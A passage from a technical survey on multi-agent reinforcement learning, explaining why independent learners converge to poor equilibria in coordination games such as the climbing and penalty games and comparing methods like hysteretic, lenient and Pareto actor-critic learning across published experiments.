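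Time is the hardest requirement to meet. For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least four actions per agent, Maddux and colleagues prove an upper bound on the convergence time that grows as exp(4/T). With more agents, the temperature T must be lower, because there are more mediocre joint actions, and together they can become more likely than the best one. Suppose five agents have ten actions each, the best joint action has a reward of 1, and the other 99,999 have rewards of up to 0.9. To guarantee that the agents play the best joint action half the time, T must be below about 0.0087, and exp(4/T) is then about 10²⁰⁰.

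That is a worst-case bound, and the actual waiting time depends on how deep the valleys are. If the other joint actions all gave a reward of exactly 0.9, there would be no valley to cross. Still, some exponential growth with the number of agents is unavoidable without further assumptions. When only one joint action gives any reward, an agent can't distinguish between its own actions until all the other agents happen to choose their actions from that joint action.

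Two papers extend log-linear learning to games with many states. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) use a critic to estimate the values of joint actions in each state. The agents then apply log-linear learning to those values as if they were payoffs. For games with a fixed number of steps and a common reward, they prove that only optimal policies keep a positive long-run probability as the noise vanishes. In *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023) combine log-linear learning with Q-learning, so that agents need not know the transition probabilities in advance, and prove that the agents come close to the best equilibrium. Their proof compares the process with one in which the values stay fixed for longer and longer stretches. In both approaches, the agents must still cross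 the valleys in each state's payoff table.

### Stochastic stability and the kind of mistake

Log-linear learning is part of a wider theory about which equilibria persist when players make rare mistakes. A joint action is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for finding such joint actions and showed that in coordination games there is typically one equilibrium that players play almost all the time in the long run when mistakes are rare.

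The calculation assigns each move a resistance R, so that the move has a probability of roughly ε^R when mistakes happen at a rate ε. For each equilibrium, one finds the set of routes leading to it from all the others that has the lowest total resistance. The equilibrium with the lowest such total is stochastically stable. In log-linear learning, the resistance of a move is the reward an agent gives up by not playing its best response. In the matching game, the resistances of leaving (A,A), (B,B) and (C,C) are therefore 25, 30 and 40, respectively. The total is 25 + 30 = 55 for (C,C), 65 for (B,B) and 70 for (A,A). The 15 in exp(15/T) is the difference between the totals for (A,A) and (C,C).

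This selection works only because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer than those that lose less. If the revising agent instead plays its best response with epsilon-greedy exploration at a small rate ε, one mistake is enough to leave any equilibrium of the matching game, regardless of its reward. The agents then spend a third of their time at each equilibrium, for an average reward of 11.7. They do worse in the climbing game, where a mistaken B or C can take them from (A,A) to (B,B), but only a mistaken A can take them back. As ε approaches zero, they spend two-thirds of their time at the poor equilibrium and a third at the optimal one.

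The best-known results concern large populations choosing between two actions. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a population whose members shift towards whichever action is currently more successful, with occasional random mistakes (mutations). In symmetric games with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one prevails in the long run. A stag hunt that pays 4 each for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 1 for hunting stag alone shows why. Hunting stag is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the others do so. If everyone hunts stag, mistakes by about a third of the population are therefore enough to move everyone to hare, while moving back requires mistakes by about two-thirds.

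Garrido-Merchán finds the same outcome for log-linear learning in a stag hunt with these incentives, where play concentrates entirely on hare as the noise vanishes. The game's potential function is highest when both agents hunt hare. The agents do not share a common reward in this game, and the result should not carry over to games with two agents, two actions and one shared reward, because the higher-reward equilibrium in those games is also the risk-dominant one.

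*The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that even the weaker property of favouring the potential's maximum can fail outside exact potential games. Other rules select good outcomes in a wider range of games by making agents explore less when their rewards are high. In one described by Zhang and colleagues, each agent is either content, and nearly always repeats its last action, or discontent, and chooses at random. After a change in the joint action, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − reward), so a reward near 1 usually ends its search and a lower one seldom does. Agents need to observe only their own rewards, but content agents experiment very rarely, each with a probability of at most εⁿ per round when there are n agents. With five agents and ε = 0.1, each content agent would experiment at most once in 100,000 rounds on average.

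Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove a similar result for games with many states. Their agents hold beliefs about one another's policies and discard beliefs that don't fit the data. They sometimes replace beliefs that do fit, though less often when they expect high rewards. In the long run, this favours approximate equilibria in which the worst-off agent does as well as possible. In the paper's application to competing firms, the firms end up colluding. In a common-reward game, all agents are equally well off, so the learning rule would favour the best of these equilibria.

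### Sudden jumps as exploration changes

Leonardos and Piliouras study agents who randomise but learn from exact averages, so their joint policy follows a smooth path. But gradual changes in exploration can still cause abrupt changes in behaviour. In the two-action game, the average reward of a pair near the poor equilibrium jumps from about 0.8 to 1.99 as the temperature rises past its critical value, and lowering the temperature again does not reverse the jump. In log-linear learning, by contrast, the long-run odds depend only on the current temperature, not on earlier ones.

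Whether a jump is permanent depends on how the QREs connect as both agents' exploration rates vary. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in two-action games the QREs form separate pieces if both agents lean towards the same equilibrium, so agents that jump from one piece to another cannot drift back. The pieces join if the agents lean towards different equilibria. In two runs of a battle of the sexes, where each agent prefers a different equilibrium (so the game is not common-reward), they kept agent 1's exploration schedule the same and changed only agent 2's, and the agents reached a different equilibrium in each run.

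They also simulated a two-agent potential game with ten actions each and random potential values between 0 and 10. From 100 starting points, one near each joint action, learning first settled at various local optima. The agents then raised exploration until their play was nearly uniform and lowered it again, and every run ended at the global optimum. Once exploration was high enough to leave a single QRE, all 100 runs had to continue from the same place, so together they count as one success in one game. The climbing game is a counterexample to the claim that this procedure always finds the global optimum.

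### Exploration in stochastic games

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend this kind of analysis to actor-critic agents in games with many states. They assume that the critics learn much faster than the policies change, so each agent works with accurate values of its partners' current behaviour. If z is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, and D is the difference between their values, then

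dz/dt = D − ηz,

where η is the weight of the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, z adds up every past advantage and never forgets one. With it, old advantages fade over a time of about 1/η.

In the two-action game, an agent has D = −1 for a over b while its partner plays b. Without a bonus, z falls by 100 over 100 units of time. If the partner then switches to a for good, D becomes 2, and the agent needs another 50 units to bring z back to where it started. With η = 0.2, z never falls below −5 if it starts at 0, and the agent recovers in about 2 units. This explains how agents can commit too early, and it holds for any rewards, shared or not. However, it assumes that the partner has already switched, which two agents stuck at (b,b) cannot do.

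Geng and colleagues test their theory on two games, neither of which is common-reward. The first is a two-state version of matching pennies, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Without exploration, the agents' policies cycled or became chaotic; with η = 0.1, they settled at a mixed equilibrium.

The second example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. If either agent defects, both move to a state where they receive no reward and have a 5% chance of leaving at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, weak exploration (η = 0.5) led to cooperation from about half of the starting policies. At η = 1.5, the equilibrium in which both agents mostly defect disappeared, and every starting policy led to cooperation. Raising η further, to 3 and 5.5, made the agents cooperate less often.

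The pattern resembles the effect of an entropy bonus in the matching game, but the poor equilibrium in this dilemma exists because the agents' interests conflict. If they split their rewards equally, each would get 2 when only one cooperated and 0 when neither did. Cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the partner did, so mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium.

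## Experiments on small games with known equilibria

With two agents and three actions each, a game has only nine joint actions, so researchers can list all its deterministic equilibria before training begins. Afterwards they only need to check which joint action the agents play. If it is (B,B) in the climbing game, the agents have converged to an equilibrium worth 7 when 11 was available. In a large task, where nobody knows the best achievable reward, researchers could only infer this from a disappointing score. Small games also take little enough compute to run thousands of times, and an experimenter can change one payoff and keep everything else fixed.

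Two agents that choose at random play the best joint action once in nine rounds on average, so almost every run that starts with random play includes it early on. If such agents still settle on a different joint action, they have almost always tried the best one already. This makes these games better suited to testing what agents learn from exploring partners than to testing whether they explore enough.

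### The original experiments

Claus and Boutilier began with an easy game in which two agents each choose between two actions and receive 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which also observe their partners' actions. Both kinds used Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature that fell by a constant factor at each interaction. Over 100 trials, both kinds soon learned to coordinate, and the independent learners reached each of the two equilibria about half the time. The joint-action learners did only slightly better, because they too averaged over their partners' behaviour when choosing actions. Claus and Boutilier attribute this advantage to wider gaps between the joint-action learners' values, which made Boltzmann exploration favour the better-looking action a little more strongly.

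In the penalty game, the penalty k ranged from 0 to −100. With larger penalties, both joint-action learners and independent learners converged less often to one of the equilibria worth 10. Under a severe penalty, early random play made A and C look bad to both agents, and they almost certainly converged to the safe equilibrium, worth 2. Under a mild penalty, a few lucky matches could make A or C look good for long enough to attract both agents.

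In the climbing game, with a starting temperature of 10,000, the agents first settled on (C,C), then moved to the poor equilibrium (B,B) and stayed there. Observing each other's actions slowed the last step, agent 1's switch from C to B. Agent 1 kept a count of its partner's past actions, so it had to see B many times before B outweighed the long record of C. Claus and Boutilier report that forgetting older observations helped in their initial tests.

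Claus and Boutilier also state a convergence theorem. If learning rates shrink at the right pace, every action keeps a non-zero probability, and exploration gradually fades, then the probability that the agents are playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1. This holds for both kinds of learner, but the equilibrium can be poor. Because exploration must fade, each move along a path like the one in the climbing game also takes longer than the last, and they doubt that the guarantee has much practical value in complicated games.

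### Optimistic exploration for joint-action learners

A joint-action learner stuck at (B,B) in the penalty game has learned that (A,A) yields a reward of 10. Claus and Boutilier proposed three exploration rules that use this information. Each is based on MaxQ, the value of the best joint action that includes a given action of the agent.

- *Optimistic Boltzmann* applies Boltzmann exploration to MaxQ instead of the average value.
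- *Weighted optimistic Boltzmann* multiplies MaxQ by the estimated probability that the partner will play the matching action.
- The *combined* rule uses a weighted average of MaxQ and the ordinary expected value.

In tests on the penalty game, ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes led to an optimal equilibrium and sometimes to the safe one. Optimistic Boltzmann did badly because A and C both have a MaxQ of 10, and an agent using the rule can't tell which of them its partner will choose. Two agents who each pick A or C at random receive an average payoff of (10 + k)/2. The weighted and combined rules both reached an optimal equilibrium every time, and the combined rule earned more while learning.

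The weighted rule works because its scores do not depend on the penalty, k. If an agent believes that its partner plays A 40% of the time, C 30% and B 30%, it scores A at 4, C at 3 and B at 0.6, whether k is −1 or −100. If one agent leans even slightly towards A, that is enough to draw the other to A. In the climbing game, the same rule would score A highest for both agents against a partner who plays uniformly at random. But the rule requires agents to observe one another's actions. Independent learners do not, and Claus and Boutilier thought that little could be done for them.

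### How independent learners can discount bad outcomes

Later researchers found that they could do quite a lot about premature convergence. Matignon and colleagues compared five algorithms for independent learners. The algorithms differ mainly in how they handle low rewards.

Decentralised Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning, run separately by each agent, so its estimates track average rewards.

In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, each agent values an action by the best result it has ever produced, assuming that any worse result was a partner's mistake. The agent changes its preferred action only when another has a strictly higher estimate, which keeps agents coordinated when two equilibria are equally good. If two agents in the penalty game reach (A,A) first, both receive 10 and adopt A. If they later reach (C,C), C only ties with A, so neither switches.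 Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds an optimal joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

Hysteretic Q-learning raises its estimates with a learning rate α and lowers them with a smaller rate β. When both rates are small, an estimate settles where the expected upward and downward moves balance. In the climbing game, if agent 1's partner plays uniformly at random and β is a tenth of α, agent 1's estimates settle at 6.7 for A, 3.3 for B and 5.4 for C. Agent 1 therefore prefers A, although A's average reward is −6.3. Against such a partner, both agents prefer A as long as β is less than a seventh of α.

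Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) tracks both the average and the highest reward of each action, and how often the highest one occurs. It then scores the action at

frequency × highest reward + (1 − frequency) × average reward.

An action that nearly always produces its best result gets an optimistic score, while one that rarely does gets a score near its average.

WoLF policy hill climbing ("win or learn fast") learns the ordinary average reward for each action and gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest average. It takes larger steps when its current policy is doing worse than its average past policy, and smaller steps otherwise. The smaller steps make it slower to react to a partner's exploration, but they do not correct the average rewards.

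Matignon and colleagues ran each method 500 times per game, with settings chosen to give the best results. Wei and Luke later ran a similar comparison with 10,000 runs per game, adding their own lenient learner, LMRL2, and SOoN, a successor to FMQ for games with many states. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at an optimal equilibrium, with Matignon and colleagues' result before the slash and Wei and Luke's after it. In the last two columns, some or all of the rewards are random, but each joint action's average reward is unchanged.

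| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, one random reward | Climbing, all rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Q-learning | 97 / – | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
| WoLF policy hill climbing | 0 / – | 0 / 4 | – / 4 | – / 7 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 / – | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 / – | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
| FMQ (recursive / original) | 100 / – | 100 / 99.6 | 100 / 99 | 58 / 39 |
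| SOoN | – | – / 100 | – / 99.95 | – / 87 |
| Lenient learner (LMRL2) | – | – / 99.99 | – / 99 | – / 90 |

In the ordinary climbing game, the methods that discount low rewards nearly always reached the optimum, while the two that average rewards seldom did. All of them can play (A,A) early on, so they must differ in what they learn from it. Both teams tuned each method separately for each game, so the percentages show how well a method can do with tuning, and we should expect lower ones on an unfamiliar game.

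### Why averaging learners ever succeed

Wei and Luke's settings also suggest why ordinary Q-learning reached the optimum at all. The exploration rate that worked best for it in the climbing game was zero. Suppose that both agents start with all their estimates at 0, always play the action they rate highest and break ties at random. A first reward of 0 changes nothing, so they draw again. Any positive reward makes them repeat the same joint action for good. A reward of −30 puts one of the agents off A, and from there they can no longer reach (A,A). Six of the nine joint actions are decisive in this way and one of them is (A,A), which gives a success rate of 1/6, or 16.7%. Wei and Luke counted 1,661 successes in 10,000 runs. The agents were apparently succeeding by luck in their opening moves, and random exploration could only make things worse. (Matignon and colleagues' 16% came from agents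 with a gradually falling temperature, so the agreement between the two studies may be a coincidence.)

Decentralised Q-learning did far better in the penalty game, at 97%, but only with the right cooling schedule. Matignon and colleagues tested several schedules with k = −100, using 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds for each. They started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor each round.

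| Cooling factor per round | Rounds spent between temperatures of 25 and 1 | Runs ending at an optimal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 320 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 642 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 1,071 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 354, ending at a temperature of 12 | 73% |

The middle column, which can be derived from the schedules, explains most of the pattern. As with a cooling entropy bonus, agents need enough time below a temperature of about 25 to develop a shared preference for A or C before they commit to B. With the slowest schedule, the run ended before this process finished. The starting temperature hardly mattered. With a factor of 0.995, the success rate was 84% when starting at 5,000 and 85% when starting at 500 or 100.

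Claus and Boutilier cooled by factors of 0.9 and 0.99 in this game, so fast cooling probably caused some of the failures they saw at high penalties. Slow cooling does not help in the same way in the climbing game, where even Matignon and colleagues' best schedule gave only 16%.

### Why optimism fails when rewards are random

Distributed Q-learning's success rate fell from 100% to 7% when Matignon and colleagues made a single payoff in the climbing game random. In this version, which Kapetanakis and Kudenko introduced in 2002, (B,B) yields 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7. An agent that remembers only the best result for each action rates B at 14 after one lucky round and A at 11, and no later result can lower its estimate of B. It attributes every 0 to its partner when the cause was chance. Wei and Luke got a 28% success rate by turning off random exploration, which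 probably gave the agents fewer chances to see the 14.

Hysteretic Q-learning has to avoid both errors. Against a uniformly random partner, agent 1 prefers C if β is more than a seventh (about 14%) of α, as in the original game. But if β is less than about 7% of α, the occasional reward of 14 makes agent 2 prefer B to A, and below about 5% agent 1 does too. Both agents prefer A only when β is between about 7% and 14% of α. This is consistent with Wei and Luke's tuning, in which the best β was 0.1% of α in the ordinary climbing game and 10% in the version with one random reward.

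Recursive FMQ succeeds in this game by a small margin. Two agents that have settled on A receive 11 every time, so A scores 11. If they had settled on B, they would receive its highest reward of 14 half the time and 7 on average, so B would score 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5. If (B,B) gave 16 or −2 instead, with the same average, B would score 11.5 and rank above A. The method is also limited to one-state games.

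Matignon and colleagues tested larger teams, of up to five agents, on a variant of the penalty game. With fixed rewards, every method succeeded in at least 91% of runs. With random rewards and five agents, recursive FMQ succeeded in 94%, hysteretic Q-learning in 56%, decentralised Q-learning in 10%, WoLF in 1% and distributed Q-learning in none. However, the random version also replaces the reward of 2 at the poor equilibria with either 12 or 6, which raises their average reward to 9, compared with 10 at the optimal equilibria. The agents therefore faced a much smaller difference between good and poor equilibria as well as noise.

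### Lenient learning

Lenient learners are optimistic at first and become less so with experience. Panait, Luke and colleagues introduced the idea for one-state games in 2006. Early in training, an agent's partners mostly choose poorly, so the agent has good reason to ignore low rewards. Later, its partners' choices are steadier, and a low reward is more likely to reflect the game itself.

In Wei and Luke's version, LMRL2, each action has its own temperature, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent plays that action. A reward at or above the current estimate always updates it. A lower one does so with probability

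1 − exp(−1/(θ × temperature)),

where θ controls how long leniency lasts. With θ = 1, an agent uses 2% of low rewards at the start and half of them after it has played the action about 700 times. With θ = 10⁷, it takes about 3,900 plays to reach the halfway point. The temperature also controls Boltzmann exploration, until the average over the agent's actions drops below 2 and it starts always playing its highest-rated action.

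This can help when both agents have settled on B because they overestimate its reward at about 14. As they keep playing B, its temperature falls, they start to include the zero rewards in their estimates, and the estimates drop towards 7. Each agent switches to A once its estimate for B falls below its estimate for A. One agent will probably switch first and receive −30, but A's temperature is still high because the agent has not been playing it, so the agent is likely to ignore the penalty and try A again. Wei and Luke show a run in the fully random climbing game in which an agent found A this way after it had stopped exploring.

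The best value of θ fell as the rewards became noisier, from 10⁷ in the ordinary climbing game to 1,000 with one random reward and 10 with all of them random. Agents facing an unknown game would not know which value to use. The method is also sensitive to its initial estimates, because a lenient learner is slow to correct an estimate that is too high. In the ordinary climbing game, success fell quickly once the initial estimates exceeded about 10.

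LMRL2 did best in the fully random game, at 90%, and Wei and Luke traced many of the remaining failures to exploration that went on too long. When they removed the switch to greedy play, they observed agents that both rated A highest after about 2,000 rounds but abandoned (A,A) for (C,C) around round 2,500. By then the agents were no longer lenient but were still exploring, so each agent's random moves lowered the other's estimate for A. Moving the switch to a temperature of around 2 made such reversals much rarer.

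### Deep reinforcement learning

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compares nine algorithms on the same two games, using neural networks instead of tables and five random seeds per algorithm. An episode lasts 25 rounds, so in the climbing game a perfect score is 275, and a pair of agents at the poor equilibrium scores 175.

The results consist of means and spreads, but these are enough to work out where each run ended. If each pair repeated a single joint action, and the spreads are standard deviations (the paper labels them confidence intervals), only one breakdown fits the published numbers:

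| Algorithm | Runs at 11 | Runs at 7 | Runs at 6 | Runs at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| COMA | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| VDN | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| QMIX | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MADDPG | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| MAPPO and three other actor-critic methods, each | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

COMA is an actor-critic method with a central critic, and VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds the agents' values together. Only 5 of the 45 runs found the optimum. Another 32 ended at the poor equilibrium, including every run of MAPPO, which had 2.5 million steps to learn a game with nine joint actions. The remaining eight ended at joint actions that are not equilibria. Most of these eight used methods that train on stored experience, and records of earlier, more random play may have kept C looking better than it was.

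In the penalty game, all nine algorithms reached an optimal equilibrium when k was 0, but all of them ended at the safe equilibrium in every run when k was −25 or lower. Tabular Q-learners reached an optimal equilibrium in 97% of runs at k = −100, so independent learning cannot fully explain the failures. The form of exploration may explain them. Independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX normally use epsilon-greedy exploration, so an agent that prefers B tries A and C equally often, even if it estimates their values differently. Its partner's average reward for A is then (ε/3)(10 + k), which is negative at any exploration rate when k is below −10. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent that rates A slightly above C also plays A slightly more often, and its partner can respond to that difference.

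These results date from 2021 and cover none of the methods designed to avoid poor equilibria. *QSIM*, from February 2026, returns to the climbing game to test a correction for overestimated values. QMIX and similar methods compute the value of the next state from the joint action with the highest estimated value, which tends to be an overestimate. QSIM replaces that value with a weighted average over the joint actions in which at most one agent deviates from the highest-valued one, giving more weight to those with similar effects to it. The paper added this correction to VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, and reports that the modified versions matched or outperformed the originals on all its benchmarks.

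The climbing game is a poor test of this correction. The agents face the same table in every round, so the value of the next state doesn't depend on their current actions. Changing that value shifts the targets for all nine joint actions by the same amount and doesn't change their order, so any improvement must come from steadier training. A higher average return would not show that the agents had reached the best equilibrium, since moving from (C,C) to (B,B) also raises their return, from 5 to 7 per round.

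### Language models that write the policies

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the same games, but each agent's policy is a short computer program written by OpenAI's language model o4-mini. The agents take turns, and on each turn the model reads the partner's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using the resulting rewards and any error messages. At the end, the procedure keeps the pair of programs that earned the most reward.

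In the climbing game, the agents played (A,A) from the start, for a combined reward of 22. In the penalty game, they reached an optimal equilibrium after one update. Taking turns removes relative overgeneralization, but on its own it would lead to (A,A) in the climbing game only if the first program played A. The more likely reason for the immediate success is that the model's instructions describe the game. Comments in the programs that Lin and colleagues print refer to securing "the 11-point payoff".

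The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can pick the best cell in a payoff table and rely on its partner to do the same. A model from 2025 could, and current models are much stronger. The experiment does not show what language-model agents would do if they had to discover the payoffs by trial and error, or if they could not read each other's programs.

### What one-state games cannot show

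Agents can easily find the best joint action by chance in all these games, but a better equilibrium that requires several joint deviations in a row is far harder to find this way. A method that reaches (A,A) in every run of the climbing game has shown that it can identify a good joint action once it has sampled one, but in a long task it might never sample one.

The payoffs in these games are also fixed, whereas in a game with many states, mistakes in one state can make the actions that lead to it look bad. Matignon and colleagues tested this with a short game designed by Boutilier. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a route to a second state, where the agents must pick matching actions to reach the best outcome and are penalised otherwise. With a penalty of 100, decentralised Q-learning reached the best outcome in 6% of runs and hysteretic Q-learning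 in all of them. Hysteretic Q-learning also always succeeded when the safe route's reward was randomly 14 or 0 and there was no penalty. With both the penalty and the random reward, it succeeded in 39% of runs, and no other method exceeded 14%.

Random transitions can mislead an optimistic learner just as random rewards can. In one of Wei and Luke's games, a poor equilibrium looks attractive only because of where random transitions may lead. Distributed Q-learning, which had solved the climbing game in every run, reached the optimum in 23% of runs of this game. LMRL2 did best, reaching it in 73%.

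Lin and colleagues' language-model agents also did worse on a longer task, a version of Level-Based Foraging. In this grid world, two agents must stand next to an item of food and load it together. Individual episodes sometimes came close to the best score, but average performance fluctuated from one update to the next and fell in the later stages.

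## Experiments on multi-step tasks built to contain a poor equilibrium

In multi-step tasks, agents have to move into position before they can cooperate, and random play rarely gets them there together. Researchers test for relative overgeneralization in such tasks by adding a penalty for attempting the cooperative action alone. An agent whose partners never attempt the action can then only lose by attempting it, so never attempting it is a Nash equilibrium for the team, usually with a return of zero.

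Christianos and colleagues use a two-agent version of Level-Based Foraging. Loading the food together earns 1 and ends the episode, while a failed attempt costs the team 0.6. Suppose both agents are next to the food and the partner tries to load it with probability p. Ignoring later steps, the other agent's expected reward is p − 0.6(1 − p) if it also tries and −0.6p if it holds back, because it shares the penalty for its partner's failed attempts. Trying is better only if p exceeds 0.6/2.2, or about 27%. A partner that picks at random among four moves and loading tries only 20% of the time, so holding back is better.

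With a reward of g and a penalty of c, the threshold is c/(g + 2c). The table applies this formula to three other tasks. In Boulder Push, two agents must work together to push a boulder to the edge of a grid. In Particle Gather, two particles must reach a landmark together. In predator-prey, at least two predators must attempt a capture at the same time.

| Task | Joint attempt earns | Lone attempt costs | Partner must try more than |
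|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 1 | 0.6 | 27% of the time |
| Boulder Push, final push | 1.1 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Particle Gather | 5 | 2 | 22% |
| Predator-prey | 10 | 2 | 14% |
| Predator-prey, larger penalty | 10 | 5 | 25% |

These thresholds apply only when the partner is already in position. Early in training it usually isn't, so most attempts fail whatever the partner does, and agents learn to stay away. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a typical result in predator-prey, where all the predators crowd into a corner of the grid.

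### Assuming that partners will do their part

Pareto Actor-Critic, the method of Christianos and colleagues, trains each agent as if its partners will respond to its action in whatever way gives it the highest return. With a shared reward, those responses are also best for the partners, so the assumption can come true once everyone has learned. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, each drawing actions from its own random policy.
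2. A critic that observes every agent's actions learns to estimate the values of joint actions.
3. For each of its own actions, an agent looks up the highest value the critic gives to any joint action that includes it.
4. The agent raises the probability of actions whose value in step 3 is above a baseline, and lowers that of the others.

Once both agents are beside the food, loading it is worth 1 to each of them, however rarely the other tries to load it. The 27% threshold no longer applies because the agent doesn't average over its partner's behaviour. The critic can also separate the effect of a partner's mistake from that of chance. In the climbing game with one random reward, an accurate critic would value (B,B) at its average reward of 7, which is below the 11 for (A,A).

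Christianos and colleagues used five random seeds to compare the method with MAPPO, MAA2C (a simpler actor-critic method with a central critic), VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and Friends Q-learning. They also tested a less computationally demanding version of their method, which estimates values only for single agents and pairs of agents.

| Task | Reached the best outcome | Other results |
|---|---|---|
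| Climbing game, two agents | Pareto Actor-Critic, pairwise version, Friends Q-learning, QPLEX | MAPPO and MAA2C settled on a worse joint action |
| Climbing game, three agents | Pareto Actor-Critic, Friends Q-learning | Pairwise version reached a poor equilibrium |
| Penalty game, k = −100 | Pareto Actor-Critic, pairwise version, QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C | Friends Q-learning often mismatched |
| Boulder Push | Pareto Actor-Critic came closest | VDN and QMIX finished the task with more failed pushes |
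| Foraging, two agents | Pareto Actor-Critic and pairwise version did best | No other method clearly exceeded zero |
| Foraging, three agents | Pareto Actor-Critic, close to 1 | Pairwise version and MAPPO earned about 0.6 |

MAPPO's success in the penalty game is surprising, because in an earlier benchmark it always ended at the safe equilibrium once k reached −25. Christianos and colleagues started their actor-critic methods with a large entropy bonus and gradually reduced it. Reducing the bonus slowly can lead agents to an optimal equilibrium in the penalty game but to the poor one in the climbing game, and both MAPPO and MAA2C followed this pattern. The bonus is therefore a likely reason for the difference between the two studies, although they may differ in other settings too.

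Friends Q-learning makes the same assumption about partners, but each agent plays the action it values most. This fails in the penalty game, which has two optimal equilibria, for the same reason as optimistic Boltzmann exploration. The agents rated A and C equally, so they sometimes chose different ones and lost 100. Christianos and colleagues credit their policy network with avoiding this, but A and C are also equal under their objective. The policy may avoid the problem because it adds up many small updates, which could turn a chance lead for one action into a lasting preference. The agents' critics also learn from the same experience, so they may favour the same action.

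Taking the maximum over partners' actions tends to overestimate values, as it does in QMIX. When the critic's target is one actual reward followed by such a maximum, these errors feed into the next estimates. On two-agent foraging, this version overestimated returns and earned much less than versions with two, five or ten actual rewards before the maximum, which earned close to 1. But actual rewards include the partners' mistakes, so using more of them brings back some of the averaging the method is meant to remove.

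Step 3 also takes a lot of computation in larger teams. If each agent has four actions, an agent with one partner has four possible responses to check, and an agent with nine partners has 262,144. The pairwise version avoids this with a deep coordination graph, which adds up a value for each agent and a value for each pair. Agents search for a good joint action by passing messages along the graph. A pairwise value can capture that two agents are penalized for attempting something alone and rewarded for attempting it together, but it cannot represent a reward that depends on three agents at once. Christianos and colleagues think this is why the pairwise version failed in the three-agent climbing game.

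Coordination graphs also help in predator-prey, where captures depend mainly on pairs. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs* tested eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Its method did best, and it learns how strongly agents should coordinate instead of fixing the graph in advance. A network that simply combined all the agents' observations could not learn to capture prey properly under a penalty. The paper attributes this partly to the size of the combined observation.

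### Removing the penalty

If agents fail because they average over their partners' behaviour, removing the penalty should help even if exploration stays the same. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the penalty in a predator-prey task with eight agents. With no penalty, every method performed well. As the penalty rose to 2 and then 5, most existing methods learned not to attempt captures and earned about zero.

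The effect of the penalty is the clearest evidence in these experiments that too little initial exploration is not the main problem. Predators that move at random are equally likely to attempt a capture together whatever the penalty, and without a penalty they succeed often enough to learn. With a penalty, they learn from the same early experience to stop trying. They then see fewer successes, so they explore too little because of how they valued their first attempts.

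*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) turns this into a training method. It first trains agents with the penalty reduced or removed, then restores the penalty and continues training from the values the agents have learned. If the algorithm trains on stored experience, it carries that over too.

With eight predators, a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, QMIX and QPLEX failed, while Weighted QMIX and QMIX with CURO succeeded. Shi and colleagues then used 16 predators on a larger grid and required three for each capture, and only CURO succeeded on this harder task. If any failed attempt incurs a penalty of 2, requiring a third predator raises the threshold from 14% to 29%, even when both partners are in position.

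QPLEX can represent any set of joint values, so limited representation cannot explain its failure. Tao and colleagues explain the failure in terms of stability. They call a joint action stable if agents who currently prefer it still prefer it after the method refits its values. QPLEX can have several stable but suboptimal joint actions, and agents that start at one of them stay there. With Weighted QMIX, the optimal joint action is sometimes unstable.

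CURO avoids this by starting with agents that already favour joint capture. If they also explore little, QMIX can fit the value of a joint capture. Carrying over old experience helped in both predator-prey tasks. Shi and colleagues explain that new failures would otherwise quickly overwrite the transferred values. The stored rewards presumably also come from the version without a penalty, so the agents would learn only gradually that lone attempts are penalised.

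CURO also worked in StarCraft battles and simulated robot tasks with altered rewards. On four StarCraft maps with a penalty for losing units, QMIX with CURO won nearly every battle, while QMIX and QPLEX alone learned nothing useful and Weighted QMIX succeeded on one map. On four robot tasks with a greatly increased penalty for moving backwards, CURO improved HATRPO on all four and HAPPO on most. CURO's main limitation, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs a reward function with an explicit penalty that the experimenter can reduce.

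### Learning without seeing partners' actions

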